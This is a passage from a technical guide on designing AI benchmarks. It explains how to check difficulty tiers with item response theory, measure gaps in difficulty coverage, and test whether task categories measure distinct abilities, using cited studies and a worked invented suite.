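The tiers agree with the results on 152 tasks (63%), while random labels would agree on about 39%. Most of the other tasks are off by one tier, and with 12 models many of those differences will be noise. The designers should read the eight tasks that are off by two tiers. Four of them are labelled tier 1 but were among the hardest, and they may have a wrong answer key, an unclear question or a time limit that is too short. The terminal-task guide says difficulty should come from the problem and not the environment, and that a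 resource limit is unfair if the prompt doesn't mention it. The other four are labelled tier 3 but were among the easiest, and they may have a shortcut, such as a library function that solves the whole task.

When a task's results don't match its tier, the designers should move it to a new tier if the task is sound. If it is unclear, they should rewrite it and do a new set of runs. They should drop any task they can't repair.

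The fit can also separate the effect of length from the effect of tier, since the designers put equal numbers of short and long tasks in each tier. Suppose the average fitted difficulty is −1.1 for short tier 1 tasks, 0.1 for long tier 1 tasks, 0.3 for short tier 3 tasks and 1.5 for long tier 3 tasks. Going from short to long adds 1.2 units in both tiers, almost as much as going up two tiers (1.4), so the tier labels would need a note about length.

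If the designers move every task to the tier that its fitted difficulty suggests, the scores of those 12 models will fall from tier to tier by construction. A fair test of the new tiers needs models that were not used in the fit. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by fitted difficulty and then ran such models, from the Qwen3 family. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. The writers' tiers are still worth keeping in a separate column, because they describe what a task demands, which fitted difficulty doesn't.

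### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Even if every difficulty label is correct, a suite can have too many tasks at one level and none at another. Sun, Yu and colleagues treat a benchmark as a distribution over difficulty, with every question weighted equally. A model's score is its average chance of success over that distribution. Two models that differ only on hard questions will therefore get nearly equal scores on a benchmark made mostly of easy ones.

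They rescale the difficulties so that the easiest question is at 0 and the hardest at 1, then measure two things. One is the benchmark's distance from a target distribution, meaning how far the questions would have to move, on average, to match it. The other is the largest gap between neighboring questions. For example, suppose a benchmark has four questions, at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and the target is an even spread, which would put them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The questions would have to move by 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, an average of 0.24, so that is the distance. The largest gap is 0.8.

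Their theorems connect these measures to what a benchmark can detect:

- *Comparing two models.* Suppose one model's lead over another never changes faster than 50 percentage points over the full range of difficulty. The lead on the benchmark can then differ from the lead on the target distribution by at most 50 points times the distance. That is 4 points for GAIA and 8 for MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. If the lead on the target is larger than this, the benchmark can't rank the two models in the wrong order.
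- *Choosing a target.* If designers don't know where on the scale one model's lead over another lies, an even spread is the only target that guarantees that the measured lead won't be smaller than the average lead. Sun, Yu and colleagues recommend it as a default for designers who have no particular use in mind.
- *Tracking progress.* If a model improves only within a stretch of difficulty that is no wider than the largest gap, the benchmark may never register the improvement, however many times it is run. If the stretch is wider, enough repeated runs will detect it.

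The worst case in the last result cannot occur under the one-parameter model, where greater ability raises the chance of success on every task. Real language models can improve unevenly, for example after training on one kind of problem, and the more unevenly they improve, the less well a single difficulty scale describes them.

Sun, Yu and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and agent tasks. On the 21 benchmarks without tools, their 12 models answered each question between 4 and 32 times. For the four agent benchmarks, including GAIA, they used published results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with one attempt per question. They fitted the one-parameter model, with an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice questions. It did better than the two-parameter model on a standard statistical criterion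 for 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits were unreliable, as were most fits with two or three kinds of ability. The data were therefore not enough to test whether one scale of difficulty is adequate.

| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap | Largest gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
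| GAIA | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.137 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.137 |

The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the average largest gap if the same number of questions fell at random between 0 and 1. For *n* questions, with one at 0 and one at 1, this is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*n*−1)) / (*n*−1).

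Ten of the 25 benchmarks have a distance of 0.10 or more, and eight have a gap that large. MATH-500 is among the most uneven, since its questions would have to move by an average of 16% of the range to be evenly spread. Sun, Yu and colleagues single out AIME for its gaps because developers use it to follow a model's progress during training. But 30 questions scattered at random, as many as AIME has, would leave gaps of about the same size, so AIME's problem is mainly that it is short. Sun, Yu and colleagues accept that the largest gap depends on the number of questions, and argue that a gap limits a benchmark whatever its cause. That seems right, but it means AIME needs more questions, not necessarily different ones. MATH-500's largest gap is much smaller than AIME's, but it is four times as large as chance would produce.

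GAIA does fairly well on both measures, although its questions no longer separate the best agents. The measures don't reflect this because they always place the hardest question at 1, however easy it has become. One extreme question can also stretch the scale and bunch the others together. GAIA's results also fit a single scale less well than AIME's. When Sun, Yu and colleagues compared pairs of models question by question, the model that was weaker overall did better in 25% of the comparisons on GAIA and in 4% to 6% on AIME. Part of that difference is noise, since GAIA has one attempt per question and AIME has 32.

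The measures would also flag the invented suite. Half of its tasks are in tier 1, so if its three tiers covered equal thirds of the difficulty range and the tasks were evenly spread within each tier, its distance from an even spread would be 0.11.

The spread of difficulty seems to affect rankings. Sun, Yu and colleagues removed questions from each of eight mathematics benchmarks so that the difficulty of the rest was more evenly spread. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation (1 means the same order) rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.895. More than half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, which went from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight correlations did not change.

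### Filling the gaps

Sun, Yu and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, BenchFill, that adds questions where a benchmark has none. It aims for the midpoint of the largest gap and works in rounds:

1. It picks the four existing questions whose difficulty is closest to the target.
2. A language model, MiniMax-M2.7, rewrites each of them into four new questions. Its prompt includes the target difficulty and up to 16 nearby questions with their difficulties.
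3. GPT-5.4 checks the answer to each new question and rejects the faulty ones.
4. The original 12 models attempt the remaining questions. The program estimates each question's difficulty from the results, keeping the models' abilities fixed.
5. The new questions join the pool from which the next round picks.

The search stops when a question is within 0.01 of the target, or after eight rounds. At least three people then check the chosen question before it enters the benchmark.

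On eight benchmarks, adding three questions shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed questions would have shrunk it by 35%, and a simpler method that rewrote random questions with the same budget shrank it by 18%. The chosen questions were on average 0.005 from their targets, compared with 0.048 for the simpler method. These distances are probably underestimates, because the algorithm picks the candidate whose estimate is closest to the target, and that closeness is partly luck. Fresh runs on the chosen questions would avoid this bias.

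Sun, Yu and colleagues used BenchFill to expand AIME 2024 from 30 questions to 50, and three other competition sets by similar amounts. Rewritten questions cause a problem for the fit because item response theory assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists paraphrases and questions that reward the same trick as common violations. If 20 of 50 questions are variants of the others, the benchmark provides less information than 50 unrelated questions would.

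Cost is a bigger obstacle for a suite with tools. At AIME's settings, one round can require up to 6,144 answers (16 new questions, 12 models and 32 attempts each), which is manageable for short text answers. If each run of the invented suite cost a dollar, a round of the same size would cost almost $200 even with a single attempt per model on each task. Its designers would do better to ask people to write tasks of the missing difficulty and run the models once on the drafts.

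### Human difficulty and model difficulty

The 2025 and 2026 studies disagree about how well measures based on people, such as schooling or solving time, predict which tasks are hard for models.

Kordi and colleagues found the weakest relationship between expected and measured difficulty. They took published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of their six datasets, fitted the one-parameter model, and compared the resulting difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, the length of questions and answers, and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH and 0.49 for reasoning steps on GSM8K, but neither measure predicted difficulty reliably across datasets. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty on MATH, and longer answers went with easier questions (−0.28) on MMLU-Pro,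 a set of multiple-choice exam questions. These results are less solid than the number of models suggests, because many models on a public leaderboard are variants of a few originals.

Solving time predicts difficulty much better, at least over a wide range. Liu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to results from several benchmarks and compared the difficulties with the times METR had recorded for people. METR's tasks range from single computer operations to research projects. Fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of time and accounted for 81% of its variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

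Krsteski and colleagues repeated this analysis on 158 tasks and got a factor of 2.23, with a 95% interval from about 2.0 to 2.5. Their data overlap with those of Liu and colleagues, so this is not independent evidence, and they describe it as a check on their own software.

GAIA allows a rough test of the rule. Annotators took 2.6 times as long on Level 3 questions as on Level 1 questions, which corresponds to about 1.2 units of difficulty. If those units work as they do in the one-parameter model, Claude Opus 4, which solved 72% of Level 1, should solve about 43% of Level 3. It solved 42%. The close match must be partly luck, because the same calculation predicts 12% at Level 3 for GPT-4 with plugins, which solved none.

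The link is weaker within a single benchmark. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, Liu and colleagues' estimates accounted for only 45% of the variation in human time, although 92% of them were within a factor of two. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, groups its tasks by how long people would need.

| Time for a person | Hard for agents | Easy for agents |
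|---|---|---|
| More than 2 hours | 76.3% | not given |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | not given |
| Less than 30 minutes | 44.4% | 11.1% |

Long tasks are usually hard for agents, but few short tasks are easy for them. The paper attributes the difficulty of short tasks to the demands of reading a screen and operating its controls, which people hardly notice. Solving time is therefore more reliable for assigning tasks to high tiers than to low ones. These studies probably differ mostly because they cover different ranges of solving time. Solving time distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones, for both people and models, when the tasks range from two minutes to ten hours, but most of the tasks in one suite are much closer in length.

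Language models' estimates of how hard people would find a task are not a good substitute for human results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard questions were for students agreed more with one another than with the students' results. The models overestimated the students' ability, and larger models were not reliably better. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with estimates of human solving times. On software tasks, the estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were too close together to separate short jobs from long ones.

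### Predicting difficulty without running the tasks

Designers who draft more tasks than they need could save money by identifying the hard ones without running any agents. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested how well this works on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. They estimated each task's difficulty by fitting the one-parameter model to the results of 497 agents, then tried to predict that difficulty, relative to the rest of the task's benchmark, from the task's description alone.

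Their most useful single predictor was how unsure a small open model was about each next word of Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning. They had Sonnet reason about how to solve each task without using any tools. Combined with similar measurements from other models and with features of the text, this measure predicted fitted difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.399, which fell to 0.225 on benchmarks that the combined predictor had not seen. The length of the description alone gave about 0.1. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.399 means putting about 64% of pairs of tasks in the right order, and 0.225 about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

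Prediction uses about a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times. At this accuracy, it can help choose which drafts to run first, but it can't set tiers. In *Messier*, Krsteski and colleagues got a weaker result (0.298) on a larger set of tasks, even though their predictor could read the answers. The two studies share authors and data, so neither independently confirms the other.

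Krsteski and Meyer also found that AUC, a popular measure for scoring such predictors, is misleading. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached 0.715, because the predicted score also depends on the agent's ability, and strong agents succeed more often. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Designers comparing predictors should look at the rank correlation within each benchmark.

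A predictor may be most useful for its errors, which designers who have already run their models can use to choose which tasks to read first. A task that is much harder than its description suggests may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and one that is much easier may have been in the models' training data.

### When the models change

The main objection to fitted difficulty, raised in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), is that every fitted number may change if different models are tested. The digit-sum question, for example, is hard for models without tools and easy for models with a code interpreter. Krsteski and Meyer add that fitted difficulty reflects anything else that makes a task harder or easier, such as a strict grader.

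In theory, the Rasch model avoids the problem. If its formula were exactly right, any group of models would give the same task difficulties, apart from chance and a shift of the zero point. When the difficulty ranking of tasks differs between groups of models by more than chance, one number per model is not enough to describe their abilities. Designers can measure how much the rankings differ.

The existing checks are encouraging but not demanding. For the benchmarks without tools, Sun, Yu and colleagues removed each of their 12 models in turn and re-estimated the difficulties from the other 11. The average correlation between the new and old difficulties was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. They did not run this check on GAIA. Liu and colleagues deleted 70% of their results at random, and the order of their difficulties hardly changed (a rank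 correlation of 0.94). But removing one model or a random set of results leaves the mix of models much the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and warns that its difficulties may not hold for larger ones.

A stricter test would fit the difficulties twice, once on the weaker half of the models and once on the stronger half, or once on last year's models and once on this year's. If a task moves by more than a tier between the two fits, its label holds for only some of the models. Designers can then report the task's difficulty for a named group of models, in a named harness, at a stated date. Tiers based on schooling have a similar limit, because they depend on whose schooling is used. Alternatively, designers can rate what each task demands using a written rubric, so that the ratings don't depend on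 which models take the test.

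## Choosing categories and testing whether they differ

Results can show that a task is in the wrong difficulty tier because tiers have an order, but categories have no order and need a different test. If a category measures one ability, models that do well on half of its tasks should also do well on the other half, and scores on the two halves should correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tasks from other categories. Many published categories fail this test. In some comparisons, scores correlate more closely between two benchmarks that use the same answer format than between two that measure the same ability.

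### Four ways to divide the tasks

Designers usually divide tasks by subject, kind of reasoning, tool or form of answer.

| Scheme | Benchmark that uses it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | MATH (seven branches of school mathematics) | Outsiders understand the labels | One subject can mix recall, calculation and long derivations |
| Kind of reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard (families that need logic, a grasp of time and so on) | The labels are closest to the abilities people ask about | A model may solve the task some other way |
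| Tool | ToolComp (search and Python, or a set of eleven tools) | Failures point to a part of the harness | A strong model may not use the tool |
| Form of answer | AIDABench (written answers, charts, spreadsheets) | Nobody disputes the labels | Each form brings its own grader |

The invented suite mixes all four kinds of category. Science is a subject, logic is a kind of reasoning, plotting is a form of answer, and calculation is mostly what the code interpreter is for. These labels make sense individually but overlap.

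### One task, three categories

Suppose one of the suite's tasks asks the model to plot how much of an 80 mg sample of iodine-131, which has a half-life of eight days, remains over the next 40 days. The task requires science to establish that the mass halves every eight days. It requires calculation to work out 80 × 0.5^(*t*/8) for enough days *t* to draw the curve (40 mg on day 8, 20 mg on day 16, 2.5 mg on day 40), and plotting to draw and label it.

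Filing the task under plotting lowers the plotting score of any model that is weak at science. Suppose a model draws 90% of charts correctly when it has the data, gets 95% of calculations right and knows 60% of the science. If half of the plotting tasks supply the data and half are like the decay curve, the model solves 90% of the first half and 51% of the second (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60). Its plotting score is therefore 71%, so someone who wants a model to draw charts from spreadsheets would underrate it by 19 points.

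One remedy is to label each task by the step most likely to go wrong, but that step differs from model to model. It works better to give each task one label per scheme and publish a separate table for each scheme. The decay task's subject would be physics, its reasoning type applying a formula, its tool a code interpreter and its answer type a chart. Designers can go further by rating each task on several abilities at once.

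Alternatively, the designers can rewrite the task so that it needs only one ability:

- *Plotting.* Supply the mass for each day and ask for the chart.
- *Calculation.* Supply the formula and ask for the mass on day 20 (14.1 mg).
- *Science.* Ask what fraction of a sample remains after three half-lives (an eighth).

If a model fails the original task and just one of these narrow versions, that version probably shows where it went wrong. The narrow versions are less like real work, though, since people who want a decay curve rarely have the data points already. A suite can keep some combined tasks in a separate group and leave them out of the category scores.

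### Agreement within and between categories

A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other constructs. For language models, researchers usually measure agreement by rank correlation.

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same method, such as multiple choice. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske therefore proposed measuring every construct with every method and comparing the correlations between all pairs of tests. Suppose a designer tests calculation and logic, each in multiple-choice and free-answer form. The correlations below are invented.

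| Pair of tests | If the labels are sound | If format dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different format | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Different construct, same format | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Different construct, different format | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Most suites don't cross task category with answer format. If calculation tasks all have free answers and logic tasks are all multiple choice, the designer can only compare pairs like those in the last row, which differ in both category and format. The correlation between the categories is about 0.5 whether the abilities differ or only the format does, so calculation and logic look like separate abilities in either case.

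### Testing 56 benchmarks for the abilities in their labels

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 existing benchmarks, running 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each. They sorted the 17 capability benchmarks into reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The other 39 test safety in seven categories, including bias and refusal (turning down harmful requests).

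They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one. They dropped another four because the models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier collection of results. The difference apparently came from how models formatted their answers. The comparison with HELM was rough, since only three models appeared in both collections. Forty-eight benchmarks remained.

Psychologists usually compare a new test with one that already has strong evidence behind it. Few, if any, AI benchmarks have such evidence, so Desai and colleagues instead compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks with the same label to the average between benchmarks with different labels.

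Capability benchmarks in the same category ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks in different categories, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed just as closely. Only summarization was distinct from the other categories. Among the safety benchmarks, many correlations within bias, refusal and safety detection were close to zero or negative, so one label probably covers several things. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks were badly constructed, because a concept like bias may have many sides.

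Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorted the benchmarks in its collection into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a small difference between categories. The median rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. (Epoch's notes on method reverse these figures, but its summary describes agreement as nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only the order given here.) Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are unreliable.

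### One ability or two for each pair

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks question by question, using item response theory. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, either with a single ability for each model or with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then measured how much the second ability improved the AUC of the predictions. If both benchmarks test the same ability, the improvement should be close to zero.

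| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Adding a second ability helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. On this evidence, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" do not mark separate abilities. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference, although this one is easy to detect. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that score higher on one kind of benchmark tend to score lower on the other, and no single ability fits both.

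All the gains look small, probably because both versions also estimate each question's difficulty, which accounts for most of their accuracy. Comparing the rows with one another is fairer than comparing them with zero.

The findings held when the team analysed 27 models released before October 2024 separately from 26 later ones. But every benchmark consisted of questions that a model answers in one turn. Using tools over many turns may reveal differences between models that reasoning and knowledge questions don't.

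### When the form of the answer matters more

Desai and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would correlate, based on whether the pair shared a construct and whether it shared a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a model judge). Shared format had about twice the weight of shared construct (0.275 versus 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether a model judge graded the answers, the weight on format rose to 0.526 and the weight on construct fell to near zero (−0.058).

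The imbalance may partly reflect which benchmarks exist. If most judged benchmarks test refusal, format and construct are correlated, and a regression can't fully separate their effects. Still, model rankings on one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those on other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those on the judged refusal benchmarks.

Giving models the same questions in two formats is a cleaner test. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did this with 200 text puzzles in which a model must find the missing entry in a three-by-three grid.

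| Model | Choosing from eight options | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the three models when the puzzles are multiple-choice and first when the same puzzles require free answers. Its gain could be chance, with only 200 puzzles, but the other two models' drops are too large to be chance. Both of those models ran with their reasoning mode off, which suggests that writing an answer takes more reasoning than picking one. A "logic" category would therefore rank these three models differently depending on which format it used.

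A single benchmark can also have the wrong label. Desai and colleagues tested for this by subtracting a benchmark's average absolute correlation with its own group from its average absolute correlation with a rival group. A positive result means that the benchmark correlates more strongly with the rival group. For BBQ, a widely reported test of bias, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype or may only have reasoned badly, and the accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

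### How much one general factor explains

Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks probably look alike because some models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect from their data, although they suggest doing so. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and named it the general factor. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this factor usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in human test scores. The share is mostly higher for language models.

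To estimate it, researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few hidden quantities that would reproduce it. In principal component analysis, the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, its share of the variation is

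(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports an average rank correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks. If every pair correlated at 0.79, the first principal component would explain 81% of the variance, close to the 79.4% that Zhu calculated. A large first component therefore mostly reflects the high correlation among the benchmarks and adds little information beyond it.

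*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) has the largest item-level dataset, from running 65 models on 109,564 questions. The table shows its result alongside three others from 2026.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks | almost 70% of all variation |
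| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 families from BIG-Bench Hard | 72% of shared variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% of all variation, 74.5% of shared variation |

Shared variation excludes anything specific to one benchmark. The four results are not fully independent, because Zhu took scores from the same commercial leaderboard, Artificial Analysis, as Haznitrama and colleagues did.

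The first component's share differs widely across samples. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the share peaked at 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% for models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer takes the drop as a sign of specialisation, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would get at least a third even if the scores were random. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the first component at about half, after estimating missing scores.

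The general factor may not be an ability. In Kearns's data, it rises with the number of parameters in a model, and removing the effect of size lowers the average correlation between test families from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of its variation. Adjusting every benchmark for release date cut the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero. Krakauer adds that models are not independent samples from a population, as people in a psychological study are meant to be. Laboratories train models on overlapping text and tune them to known benchmarks.

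The number of factors also depends on how the scores are scaled. When Kearns stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a gain from 90% to 95% counted for more than one from 50% to 55%, three factors with shares of 41%, 37% and 14% replaced the single dominant one. Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard data, but the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. One such figure isn't enough reason to merge all of a suite's categories.

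### When structure and prediction disagree

Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's data, including GDPval (professional assignments) and Terminal-Bench, imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. Zhu calls them economic benchmarks, and they are the closest thing in these studies to a tool-use category. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis, then tested in two ways whether the four measure something the other eight don't.

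In the structural test, Zhu found no separate economic factor after removing the effect of release date. The second factor had a strength of 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data of the same shape can reach. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. Zhu concludes that the two tests disagree and that designers should report both.

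The results seem compatible, because the structural test can miss real categories. Suppose a leaderboard has 12 benchmarks in four categories of three, with Epoch AI's correlations of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The categories are real by construction, but the first principal component would explain 72.5% of the variation, with an eigenvalue of 8.7, and the next three would have eigenvalues of 0.54 each. A common rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, so an analyst who followed it would find a single factor and wrongly conclude that the categories do not differ.

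The predictive test has weaknesses too. Using three factors instead of one also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones. Zhu's result is therefore evidence that one number isn't enough for this leaderboard, but much weaker evidence that economic tasks form a category. To predict each economic benchmark, the test also used the other three. Zhu says hiding all four together would be a sharper test, but did not run it. The advantage of three factors reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well.

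Krumdick and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on a larger scale. They used a version of item response theory with several abilities to predict a model's scores on 112 unseen tasks from its answers to 16 questions, with an average error below seven percentage points. This version was more accurate overall than one with a single ability, but with a fixed set of questions the two were about equally accurate up to about 32 questions. Their errors after 16 questions were also nearly identical (5.5 and 5.4 points) when the task was only to predict more questions from a benchmark already sampled. Separate abilities seem to matter mostly for predicting results on other kinds of task. The dataset leaves out most reasoning models and long tasks with tools.

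### Differences that a general factor can hide

A strong general factor describes differences between models, and a single model can still score much lower in one category than in another. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on logic and 20%, 40% and 60% on plotting. The two categories correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation between models, yet every model scores 30 points lower on plotting. Someone who needs charts would want to know that, even though the gap may only mean that the plotting tasks are harder.

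The range of models affects the correlation between categories even more. Suppose a model's score in each category is its general ability plus a category-specific part, which has a standard deviation of about five points across models. Among models from several years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 15 points, and two categories would then correlate at 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. On a shortlist of similar models, that standard deviation might be only three points, and the correlation would be 9 / (9 + 25), or 0.26, even though the category-specific differences are just as large. Epoch AI likewise warns that its correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide span of release dates.

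The best evidence that categories measure different abilities comes from training that changes one ability more than the rest. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They preferred to describe the results with one general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. Model size was strongly associated with the general factor but had almost no association with the factor for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and responses, was associated with a rise of 1.82 in the IFEval factor and a slight fall (−0.22) in the general one. These are only associations, since nobody assigned the tuning at random, but they fit what we should see if following instructions is a separate ability.

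BIG-Bench Hard did not pass this test, because the factor specific to it had no clear link with size or with any kind of tuning. Researchers chose its tasks for their difficulty, which is not enough to make them a category. Hardy and colleagues also shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, and the more flexible statistical models still fitted well. The benchmark names therefore explain only part of what remains after the general factor is removed.

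Epoch AI also found a second component in its results. Models that scored high on it tended to be strong at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced maths, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. Either one underlying ability drives everything (a "deep" world), or the abilities are separate and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them (a "contingent" world). Epoch AI treats the second component as only weak evidence for the contingent explanation because it is barely larger than expected by chance.

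If the contingent explanation is even partly right, category scores are useful, because a developer can neglect one ability while the others improve. But the reply shows only that differences are possible, so a designer still has to show that a particular suite can detect them.

### Earning a category label

Zhu notes that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. Designers of a new suite can gather such evidence by comparing its parts with one another, without studying dozens of other benchmarks.

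The designers of the invented suite would first define each category in writing, including what it leaves out, and have two people label every task without seeing each other's choices. They would then split each category's 60 tasks into two halves, each with 15, 10 and 5 tasks from the three tiers. They would score each model on both halves and correlate the two sets of scores across models. Invented results might look like this.

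| First half | Science, second half | Calculation, second half | Plotting, second half | Logic, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Calculation | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Plotting | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Logic | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

The diagonal gives the agreement between two halves of one category, which is the most the designers could expect from any pair. Agreement between science and calculation is almost as high as agreement within each, so these results don't support separate labels for them. Logic is probably distinct, and plotting looks very distinct.

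Twelve models were enough to compare tiers but are too few to test whether categories differ. With 12 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.42 to 0.94. With 50 models, it runs from 0.67 to 0.88, which still leaves the result for logic uncertain. Running 50 models on 240 tasks would cost about $12,000 at a dollar a run. Models from one family also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so Desai and colleagues resampled whole families to calculate their intervals. The designers should do the same.

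Plotting is the only category graded by a model judge, so the judge could be causing its low correlations with the other categories. To check, the designers could grade the plotted data by program alone and see whether the correlations stay low. They could also add some logic tasks with written explanations for the same judge to grade. If scores on those tasks correlate more with plotting scores than with other logic scores, the judge is responsible.

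The designers can then look for evidence from outside the suite:

- *Prediction.* The plotting score should predict results on another plotting benchmark better than the suite's overall score does. Zhu recommends a similar test for any new benchmark, alongside a structural test on scores adjusted for release date.
- *Intervention.* Taking away the code interpreter should lower calculation scores much more than logic scores. If both fall equally, the categories depend on the tool to the same degree, and that is no evidence for separate labels.
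- *Similar models.* The pattern should survive among models of similar overall strength, since those are the models people choose between.

Few designers could do all of this for every category. They should start with the split into halves, because it uses results they will already have if they test enough models.

### When a category fails

If designers can't tell two categories apart, they can merge them. A combined science and calculation category would have 120 tasks, which would cut the standard error of a 60% score from about 6.3 points to 4.5. Merging also removes arguments about where tasks like calculating the mass of iodine on day 20 belong.

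If scores on two halves of a category's tasks don't agree, the category may cover several abilities, as the safety labels probably do, or its tasks may be too few or too noisy to give a reliable measurement. Adding tasks of the same kind would raise the agreement if noise were the cause. If agreement stays low, the designers should split the category or narrow its definition.

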